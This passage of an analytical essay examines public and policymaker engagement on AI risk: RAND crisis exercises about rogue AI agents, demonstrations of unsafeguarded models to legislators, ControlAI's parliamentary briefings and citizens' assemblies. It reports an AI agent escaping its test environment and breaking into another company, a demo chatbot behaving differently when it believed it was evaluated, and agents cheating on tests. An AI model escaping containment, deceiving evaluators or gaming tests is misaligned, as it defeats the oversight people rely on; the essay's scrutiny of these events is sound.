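Disclaimers don't seem to work very well either. One reader thanked the organisers of the animal welfare game for their "incredibly in-depth forecasting". A participant found it striking that every run ended with the United States and China close to war, although the same organisers had written the scenario and run each game. In the Warsaw game, a frustrated donor tried to assassinate the US president. The next day, a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk, and Sentient Futures mentioned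 this as a sign that outrageous events in the game were less implausible than they had seemed, although Kirk's death had nothing to do with animal welfare, AI or donors.

The AI Futures Project could measure the problem easily, because its dice already decide at random whether a game has a hostile or a friendly AI. Organisers could ask players, before and after each game, how likely it is that the first superhuman AI will have goals its makers did not intend, and then compare the two kinds of game. If both groups gave the same average answer beforehand, but afterwards players who had met the hostile AI averaged 60% and those who had met the friendly one averaged 40%, the 20-point gap would come from the story they played through, because a roll of the dice contains no information about real AI.

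## Crisis exercises and live demonstrations for officials and lawmakers

Lawmakers and officials can write laws, hold hearings and spend public money, so events for them can change policy most directly. *Intelligence Rising* and the AI 2027 exercise have mostly drawn researchers, students and activists. RAND also invites current and former officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies to its Day After AGI exercises, and some of the players could one day have to deal with a real AI crisis. Other organisations have taken live demonstrations of AI to state capitals and to Congress. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI explains the danger to politicians one at a time, without exercises or demonstrations.

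### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A Day After AGI exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator chairs the meeting as the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, who then argue about what to recommend. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they argue again.

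*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

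The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they thought America and China would have to quickly lock down their networks together. Because a president can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, the players looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

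The second turn is set a week later. The committee learns that the attackers are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. In all four runs, the players wanted to fight back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four groups also wanted to work with China, ideally through a back channel set up beforehand by the two governments. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise any of this.

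RAND drew up a list of preparations from these discussions. The most important were the ability to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, probably with help from AI companies; backup systems for critical infrastructure; and a detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.

The script made part of this list almost inevitable, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity and the players asked for better ways to identify attackers. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because a wrong guess in the first week could make the right response impossible in the second.

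A real incident in July 2026 makes the request for quick identification look sensible. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), the agent had reportedly been loose for a week before OpenAI realised. By then, the FBI had already received a report of the attack. RAND's fictional committee also has to wait a week for its answer.

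Of the exercise's 50 players, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials took part in the same session, while another session had one official among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues don't report whether the officials gave different advice from the analysts. Their evidence consists of notes that RAND staff took during the sessions, and they report no survey from before and after, so readers can't tell whether any player's view of AI changed. Donors who also fund AI safety work, including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, helped fund the research, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings.

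RAND has since run other scenarios. In another report called *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises whose participants were closer to the intended audience. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks.

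It is hard to trace any policy to these exercises. RAND's players had wanted, among other things, a way to shut down dangerous systems, and in July 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. But the bill appeared nine months after the Robot Insurgency report and at about the time OpenAI's agent escaped, and the escape is a much more obvious cause. Crediting RAND would require evidence that a sponsor or an aide had played the game, or that a passage in the bill came from the report. Outsiders can't check who played, because RAND doesn't name its players.

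RAND plans to test its own advice by running the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place. If groups still can't agree on a response even when they learn the attacker's identity immediately, the government might do better to spend its money on backup systems.

### Demonstrations in state capitals and Congress

Live demonstrations use AI tools that already exist, so they don't need an invented crisis. Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the Civic AI Security Program, or CivAI, to show officials how criminals can use AI for fraud and disinformation. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes their visit to Sacramento in May 2025. They showed legislative staff phishing emails, fake news stories and deepfakes made with public tools and information from sources like LinkedIn. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California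 State Assembly, let them clone his voice and image. He found the copies "strikingly accurate" and called the presentation a wake-up call.

CivAI deliberately doesn't recommend any policy. That makes its presentations easier to trust, but it also leaves no specific policy change to look for afterwards. State legislatures were already acting on AI. By that month, 25 states had laws on election deepfakes, and California's governor had signed at least 17 bills on generative AI the year before. The event in Sacramento may have strengthened Lowenthal's support for further rules, but it came too late to explain these laws.

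CivAI's clearest practical result was in Arizona. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for the secretary of state, passed the demonstration on to election officials in all 15 counties and to several other states. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he told Pluribus News. His remark fits the As-If Machine experiments, in which a scenario about people's own lives made a risk feel closer. Election officials can also act on the risk immediately, such as by calling back to check an unusual request, whereas a state legislator needs a majority to pass a bill.

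On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that openly sought legislation, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building. *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) names one member of Congress who attended, Bill Foster of Illinois, and reports that many staffers came too. They tried tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments. The group was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass a law.

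Most of the exhibits the group described were about people misusing AI. One team from MIT instead showed a hospital chatbot that they had told to keep costs down, which it did only when its programmers appeared to be evaluating it. This is closer to the worry about losing control of AI, since the chatbot was misleading the people in charge of it. The team had chosen an undramatic example and worded its instructions carefully so that the chatbot would behave the same way every time. A demonstration like this shows that a model can deceive its developers, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

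On 22 April 2026, at the invitation of the House Committee on Homeland Security, researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) let members of the House question AI models behind closed doors. These models lack the usual safeguards, so they answer questions that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse. NCITE, which studies such models, is based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha and funded by the Department of Homeland Security.

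The article the committee reprinted in *ICYMI—Politico* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) reports that the researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on the celebrations for America's 250th anniversary. The model with safeguards refused, but the one without them produced a plan. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer within three seconds. August Pfluger of Texas called it "really scary". Andy Ogles of Tennessee was struck by how easily anyone could get such tools.

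NCITE returned on 1 September with six researchers and eight students for an all-day exhibition. According to NCITE (2026), a congressional staffer who had just received instructions for a terrorist attack asked the chatbot whether to go through with it, and it replied, "Yes, you should." Don Bacon, a Nebraska congressman, had not known such models existed. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said no briefing paper could replace typing the question oneself.

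These reactions were vivid, but the only recorded action after the April event was an invitation for NCITE to return. NCITE says that it first showed the models to the 33-member committee and that impressed lawmakers then asked for demonstrations for everyone, but *Politico* reported that the April session was already open to the whole House. NCITE's article about the September visit doesn't mention any bill, hearing or funding that resulted from April, and it was published too soon after that visit to record what followed it.

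By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The sponsors it names don't include Foster, Garbarino or any other member whom organisers or reporters identified at the demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that the demonstrations didn't influence the proposals, because staffers who attended may work for the sponsors.

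Two days after NCITE's exhibition, the sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI expressed alarm at recent reports of AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) opens by calling these real incidents a "warning shot".

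The demonstrations also don't show how much a model would help an attacker, which lawmakers need to know. Garbarino saw that a model would answer his question, but he couldn't judge whether the plan would work or how much of it a determined person could have found with a search engine. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task to people with and without the model and have experts mark the results. The chatbot's "Yes, you should" horrified the staffers, but it is even less informative, because a model without safeguards may agree with almost anything and somebody already planning an attack doesn't need its approval.

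A useful law is also harder to design than it may seem after a shocking demonstration. NCITE counts more than 5,000 models with no safeguards, up from none in 2023. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where the police can't see what they ask it. Requiring companies to strengthen the safeguards on future models would not remove the copies people already have. A briefing that covered this would be less frightening, but it might be more useful to its audience.

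### ControlAI's plain briefings

ControlAI lobbies politicians to ban superintelligence. Its staff began with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to members they had never met. A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez, a ControlAI policy adviser, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it usually starts with a printed copy of the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The politician reads the list of signatories, which includes the heads of the leading AI companies. The adviser then explains why these people are worried and what Parliament could do, and hands over newspaper articles.

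At the end, the adviser asks the politician to sign a public statement. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and one in three agreed to sign. Early on, staffers and MPs had wrongly predicted that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Americans surveyed by Trippenbach and colleagues found messages about existential risk the least compelling, but the share of politicians who agreed suggests that they may respond to the word differently.

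A signature is better evidence than a gasp during a laptop demonstration, because it is public and opponents can quote it. But we can't tell from the one-in-three figure how many politicians changed their minds. Everyone in the sample had accepted an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI, and some may have already held the same view. There is also no comparison group of similar politicians who weren't briefed.

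The statement is also easier to sign than it first appears. Its opening sentence says that scientists and company heads *have stated* that the risk of extinction should be a priority, which is true whatever the signatory believes. The middle commits signatories to the view that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. The last sentence calls on Britain to keep the Labour government's existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems. Supporters can still want quite different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities as well as official recognition of the threat.

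The numbers have grown since. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they sat down for a meeting went on to sign. If that rate applied to 160 people, about 78 signatures came from the meetings:

0.485 × 160 ≈ 78

That leaves about 47 people who signed without a briefing or before theirs began. Some had presumably heard about the campaign from colleagues. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, existing supporters made introductions and new ones became easier to win. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two therefore can't be due to better briefings alone. García Martínez also credits outside events, such as the spread of sexualised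 deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

ControlAI could estimate its effect with a waiting list. It could take 100 politicians who had agreed to a meeting, brief 50 chosen at random in the spring, and brief the other 50 in the autumn. If 20 of the first group and five of the second had signed by the summer, the briefings would have produced about 15 signatures. That estimate would probably be too low, since politicians in the first group would talk to those still waiting.

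lgonza tries a different comparison, with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited about 94 supporters a year with roughly three people working on Parliament, which is fast. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, needed five and a half years to reach 246. But the commitments differ so much that the rates mean little by themselves, and lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that works with ControlAI, as they acknowledge. The most successful campaign on their list, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, had 412 MPs sign a parliamentary motion. It also had some 200,000 members of the public writing letters, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch.

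More parliamentary activity followed ControlAI's briefings than followed any of the demonstrations. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits the group with these and with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff testified. In March a supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. The amendment is the best evidence that the briefings had an effect of their own, because the MPs proposed it four months before OpenAI's agent escaped.

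In September, after that incident, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI wrote, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and few of these become law, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government also rejected a kill switch. Two years of briefings have produced a coalition, several debates and a draft law, but the law has not changed.

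This record doesn't show that plain talk works better than demonstrations. ControlAI asks for a signature and CivAI makes no recommendations, so the request may matter more than whether there is a demonstration. One politician interrupted García Martínez to ask what a single lawmaker could do about superintelligence, and since then the briefings have brought up practical steps earlier. García Martínez also jokes that one robot doing a backflip conveys more than any polished pitch. ControlAI could test the effect of demonstrations by including a short one in a random half of its meetings and making the same request at the end of all of them.

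### Is this public engagement?

The public has no part in most of these events. NCITE's April session took place behind closed doors, and its researchers concealed the names of the models. A member of Congress who left convinced couldn't show constituents why, and independent experts couldn't check whether the models' answers were any good.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, participants mostly treated the public as something to manage. Two of the four groups discussed how people might react. They worried about panic and wanted messages that would guide civilians to help, but disagreed about what would be helpful. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. Two groups raised civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into large numbers of products, but nobody represented the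 people whose cars and power supplies the committee was proposing to switch off.

The usual reply is that officials make the decisions. NCITE's director, Gina Ligon, said the centre had shown its findings to the people who need them because they will make the laws. People elect representatives partly to look into matters voters don't have time to study, and representatives need help with AI. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most MPs have three to five staff, who are busy with constituents' problems.

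AI companies will also talk to the government whether or not anyone else does. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, so the comparison is a little unfair, but ministers have more power over policy.

The reply is a good reason to brief officials, but it doesn't justify doing so in secret or make a briefing a form of public engagement. ControlAI comes closest to meeting the objection because it publishes the names of the politicians who support it, so voters can ask them to explain their support. But voters had little to do with winning that support. The group's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures. Otherwise, the briefings include the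 public's views only through polling. ControlAI's advisers tell politicians that 87% of Britons want developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, but that figure doesn't measure what people would give up for such proof.

American voters may have influenced Congress more in the November 2026 midterm elections than any live demonstration has. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That gives Congress a strong reason to act on AI, but the figure doesn't distinguish voters who want the government to license dangerous models from voters who don't want a data centre near their homes.

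## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls in Switzerland, Scotland and the United States

To work out which of those things they want, and what they would give up to get them, people need good information and enough time to argue. Mini-publics provide both to a small group chosen by lot. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of letting randomly chosen citizens decide back to ancient Athens. It has revived since about 2010, most famously in Ireland, where mini-publics considered same-sex marriage and abortion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies worldwide by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI Governance*.

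### How 7,000 letters produced an assembly of 40

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. The association Demoscan designed and ran the meetings. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 randomly selected people aged 16 and over. Each received a letter asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they could spare four days. 734 people answered and 177 volunteered, about one in 40 of those invited.

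The volunteers already differed a little from respondents as a whole. About 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents. Only 6.8% placed themselves at the right end of the political scale (8 to 10 out of 10), compared with 11.2%.

A simple lottery would have carried these differences into the assembly, so the organisers weighted the draw in favour of volunteers from underrepresented groups. About 15 of the 87 volunteers with degrees got a seat (17%), compared with 25 of the 90 without (28%). When somebody dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

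Weighting can correct only for characteristics the questionnaire covered, so it can't make up for the absence of people who threw the letter away because AI bores or confuses them. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little. A few refusals also make a visible difference in a group of 40. Eight of the members came from Jura, one of Switzerland's smallest cantons.

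The assembly met over two weekends, a fortnight apart. On the first day the members agreed on discussion rules, such as listening and sharing speaking time. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center, gave a lecture on how AI works and what it takes to build it. Two members of the national parliament then discussed regulation, data security and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day the members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++. They then wrote down their hopes and worries in small groups and voted to narrow the results to eight clusters of issues.

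On the third day, they reduced the eight clusters to five issues and set objectives for each. On the last day, small groups drafted proposals and brought them to the full assembly. Members debated the wording while someone edited it on a large screen, and they voted when they had to choose between proposals.

A deliberative poll shares many features with a citizens' assembly, including the chance to question competing experts, as *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains. Participants don't have to draft anything, though. The poll produces percentages, which can show how many people changed their minds, but only on questions the organisers thought to ask. An assembly can propose something that nobody had listed in advance.

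### What the Swiss assembly asked for

The assembly made 20 proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large. The most ambitious was a new federal office for AI and new technologies, which would define and carry out a national strategy. Members also wanted long-term public funding for AI research, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label certifying that a person made a text or picture.

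All 734 respondents had been asked in the questionnaire how much various problems worried them. Comparing their answers with the proposals shows which worries the assembly addressed.

| Problem | Very or extremely concerned | Closest response from the assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and other malicious uses | 81% | A federal task force on cybercrime |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% | A label for human-made work |
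| Loss of privacy | 65% | Legislation and an independent audit body |
| AI that is too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% | No proposal; a sentence in the preamble |
| Job losses | 59% | A levy on providers, retraining, changes to unemployment insurance |
| Biased decisions | 50% | The same audit body |

Some of these proposals would be hard to carry out. To collect the levy, an official would have to show that a particular company's AI had destroyed a job that would otherwise have lasted. The assembly didn't estimate the cost of several others, including one for sports clubs, scouts and theatres to keep people from spending all their time with machines.

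Members also suggested local events to teach people about AI, and gave interactive simulations and forum theatre as examples.

The published account has no vote counts, so it is hard to tell how much support each proposal had. The best substitute is the questionnaire that 39 of the 40 members completed at the end. Their average satisfaction with the final report was 10.4 out of 11, and nobody gave a negative rating. That suggests broad agreement with the package as a whole, but a member could have disliked the levy and still given a high score because they loved the task force.

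The members also reported seeing AI significantly more favourably, in the statistical sense. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift in a deliberative poll that Meta and Stanford ran in four countries. At Harvard, by contrast, an hour with Nate Soares left the audience more worried about extinction. These results are compatible, since someone may like AI more for its uses in medicine and also fear it more. But they would also occur if people moved towards the outlook of whoever had briefed them.

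The Swiss assembly had no control group, although the organisers had an excellent one available. It could have consisted of the 137 volunteers who answered the first questionnaire but did not attend, mostly because a weighted lottery did not select them. Asking them the same questions again in late November would have shown how much of the shift came from the assembly.

The AI Center set up the assembly on its own initiative, as no government had asked for its advice, with funding from the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. The center describes the proposals as a working basis for political and academic debate. In EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Salathé hopes the next step will be a nationwide assembly.

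### Edinburgh's assembly of representatives

*Governing the Future*, the University of Edinburgh's May 2026 report on AI, calls for a citizens' assembly but did not come from one. It describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" held on 26 March, whose 99 participants came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. The report doesn't mention choosing them by lottery. Someone who represents an organisation arrives with a position to defend and a good deal of knowledge, whereas most people chosen by lottery have neither.

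The day's three sessions covered infrastructure, the adoption of AI, and ethics and governance. Experts opened each session. Participants then moved to 13 tables, where they talked first in pairs and then as a whole table. Each table had a different question to provoke argument and had to write three policy actions on cards. Facilitators pinned the cards to a wall, grouped similar ones and marked duplicates to show where tables agreed.

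Access to patients' records was one of the most contentious subjects. Participants proposed that a company wanting Scottish health data should have to show a benefit to society and a contribution to science as well as a profit. Some doubted that companies should have access at all. The session didn't settle that question, or how to protect patients once a model trained on their records in a secure system is used outside it.

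The report recommends that any new commercial data centre in Scotland set up a trust to benefit people living nearby, as wind and solar farms already do. It also recommends clear public information on how much water Scotland's AI infrastructure uses, where its energy comes from and how much carbon it emits. Participants thought large projects would need this openness to win public consent, although some doubted that environmental concerns would change what governments or companies did.

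It is uncertain how closely the 16 recommendations follow the participants' wishes, because the university states that it is presenting them itself and that they are not a verbatim record. The difference may matter for health data. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, a news article about the report, says that participants called for a statutory requirement of public benefit. The report recommends "improved mechanisms and guidance", which a government could provide without passing a law.

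Two of the recommendations would also benefit the university that published them. One is for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. The other is for the British government to establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI, with the university as its institutional partner. The participants may well have wanted both, and the university has experts in deliberation, including Oliver Escobar, who designed the day. But readers would trust the recommendations more if the university had published the cards.

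The report doesn't include an official response, or any promise of one, from the Scottish or British government. The university itself had commissioned the event.

### Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislature passed one of America's first broad AI laws in 2024, covering software that helps to make "consequential decisions" about people, such as whether they get a job or a home. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says Thats Not Enough* (2026), companies that used high-risk systems had to have a policy for managing the risk of discrimination and assess each system's impact. They also had to tell people before using a system to make a consequential decision about them, and explain the decision afterwards.

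In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on this law with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that make and use these systems. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the lab's summary, describes the poll's design but not the changes in opinion, which the lab leaves to a separate final report.

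The sample sizes limit what the poll can detect. Suppose half of the control group supports a rule after the event. If researchers compare only the final answers, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups is roughly:

- national sample: 1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) ≈ 9 percentage points
- Colorado sample: 1.96 × √(0.25/52 + 0.25/67) ≈ 18 percentage points

A smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers makes the estimate more precise, but the Colorado group is still too small to show anything except a large shift. This is unfortunate because Colorado's legislators were the ones with a decision to make.

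The lab's method is stronger than the Swiss one in other ways, because it uses control groups and leaves less room for a single lecturer to shape the outcome. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes how small groups on Stanford's online platform work through a list of topics and vote to move on when they have said enough. They then draft, edit and rank questions for a panel of experts.

Soon after the poll, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. The original was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but Government Technology reports that the legislature had postponed enforcement to 30 June. According to a summary by the Colorado General Assembly, the new law requires a company to describe in plain language what part the software played within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. People can correct false data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.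 Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Member Comparison Final CAIA Revisions* (2026) adds that companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general has said that enforcement will wait until the detailed rules are finished.

Within a year of the poll, Colorado had replaced the law that the participants had studied. I know of nothing that connects the two events. To establish a connection, someone would have to find a reference to the poll in a hearing, an amendment or a legislator's explanation of their vote. More than 50 civil society organisations had taken a public position on the postponement alone, so legislators had many views to consider besides those of the 52 participants.

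### Where was loss of control?

None of these three events made recommendations about extinction or focused its discussions on loss of control. Colorado's dealt with a law on predictive algorithms, such as those that rank job applicants, and a group deciding what a landlord must tell a rejected tenant has no reason to discuss superintelligence.

In Edinburgh, the organisers chose the three themes and wrote the questions for the tables. Their report acknowledges that it leaves out some topics, such as national security, and describes the day's recurring theme as "not whether AI should be developed, but on whose terms". Participants came closest to discussing control over AI when they insisted that a human should stay meaningfully involved in important medical decisions. That addresses the risk of a tired doctor approving whatever the screen suggests, rather than the risk of a system that resists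 correction.

The Swiss case is more puzzling, because the members chose their own issues and the public had raised the issue of uncontrolled AI. When the 734 respondents picked up to two priorities for Switzerland's AI policy, 40% included preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, more than twice as many as chose protecting workers from unemployment. Yet the assembly devoted one of its five issues to work and none to uncontrolled AI. The preamble calls for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions on their own, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", but none of the proposals specifies those limits.

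The programme probably contributed to this. The published outline of the lectures and hearings covers the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, open models, Swiss initiatives, regulation and data security. It doesn't list a session on whether people could lose control of AI. The 40 members may also have been less worried about this than the 734, or have preferred problems that a Swiss federal office could act on, such as retraining bookkeepers, to ones beyond its power, such as stopping a laboratory in California. Finally, on the third day the members set aside one of their eight clusters as a separate theme, which the report doesn't name.

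Other mini-publics on AI have had similar limits. The first six themes in *Une vision citoyenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a Belgian citizens' report for the European Union, are work, education, economic power, research, the environment and deepfakes. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents in an "Industry-Wide Forum" that had AI companies as partners. Stanford CDDRL, the university's centre for research on democracy, describes the forum's subject as how agents should be deployed and developed. As in Edinburgh, this wording presupposes that someone will deploy and develop them.

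Some researchers would think it sensible that extinction was absent from the assemblies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They want attention to move from the worst imaginable outcome to how AI is built into society now, including the power of the companies that own it, as it more or less did in the assemblies.

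But a topic can be missing because the members set it aside or because the organisers never scheduled it. If the Swiss members had heard the best cases for and against worrying about loss of control, and had then chosen to spend their time on jobs, their choice would be evidence of what the public thinks on reflection. If nobody presented either case, the omission reflects only the timetable. An organiser could distinguish the two by giving the subject one morning, with a speaker on each side, and letting the members drop it in the afternoon.

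### America in One Room, a year later

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed deliberative polling, ran its best-known American test in September 2019. The event, America in One Room, brought 523 registered voters to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, healthcare, the environment and foreign policy. The research organisation NORC had recruited them through a random sample of addresses. They answered the same questions before and after the event, and *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) notes that they couldn't see their earlier answers the second time.

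Bzdek (2026) reports in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% after deliberation. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% once they had considered the cost. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them, and significantly so on 19.

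There is good reason to expect such effects to fade. The theory of rational ignorance, discussed in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, holds that people don't study policy because one vote is so unlikely to change anything. In Dallas, each participant was one of a handful of people around a table, which gave them a reason to understand the issues. After they went home, each was again one voter among more than 150 million and had less reason to keep learning.

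Fishkin and colleagues tested this in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024). They questioned the participants and a control group again about a year after the event. They needed the control group because the intervening year included the start of the Covid pandemic and most of a presidential campaign, either of which could have changed the participants' politics. The people who had deliberated still differed significantly from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted. The researchers attribute this to political engagement, which the event seems to have raised.

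This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than there is for any of the plays, films or rituals. Most of the anxiety from *The Day After* had gone in three days. But the main finding is about engagement and voting. People can follow politics more closely for a year and still drift back to their old opinion about deportation, so campaigners shouldn't assume that an assembly will produce lasting support for a particular AI rule.

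A national campaign may also have helped, by reminding the participants of the subjects they had discussed throughout the year after Dallas, much as the fridge magnets reminded students of the film about the sea. AI is in the news often enough to do the same for the Swiss members. Their organisers could check this by questioning them again, along with the 137 volunteers who didn't get a seat.

### What an AI assembly should decide

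Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four tasks and thinks assemblies suit some much better than others. They are very good at saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept in return. They are bad at diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share widely. They shouldn't manage an emergency either, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do in one and judge afterwards whether the officials kept within those limits.

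The OpenAI agent that escaped in July 2026 is a useful test of this scheme. The company reportedly took a week to notice. An assembly of forty citizens would not have helped find the agent, and the incident would have ended before the Federal Statistical Office could supply their addresses. But the citizens could have helped decide when the government may switch off machines that people depend on, a question RAND's players discussed with no members of the public present. An assembly might decide, for example, that a minister can close a data centre for three days on the advice of two independent experts, must go to a court for any longer, and can never cut off a hospital. Officials would then have a rule to follow in an emergency that the public had helped set.

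Judgements about values and facts are harder to separate than this division suggests, because how much risk people will accept depends on how much they think there is. A member who puts the chance of losing control of AI at one in a million will want different laws from a member who puts it at one in five, even if they care about the same things. Specialists can't settle the number for them, because specialists disagree. Soares thinks disaster is the likely outcome, while Bareis and colleagues think such futures can be neither proved nor disproved.

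Members could get round some of this by making their recommendations conditional. They might say that they would accept a chance of catastrophe of one in 100,000 a year from the most advanced systems but not one in 1,000, and leave it to others to find out which is closer to the truth. They would need help with the arithmetic, because small risks add up. At one in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 5%:

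1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

Someone also has to make the estimate for a rule like this, and a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to make it low. So the assembly would have to set the limit and say who makes the estimate.

Critics of assemblies worry about expert framing, meaning that whoever picks the speakers steers the result. Some facts about the Swiss assembly support this concern. Salathé's centre hosted the event, and Salathé taught the members on both information days. Among the members' proposals was lasting public money for AI research, with EPFL and Apertus, a language model that EPFL helped to build, as examples. The members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11. This is reassuring about how Salathé presented the material, but it is weaker evidence about the choice of topics, because the members could only judge the lectures they heard.

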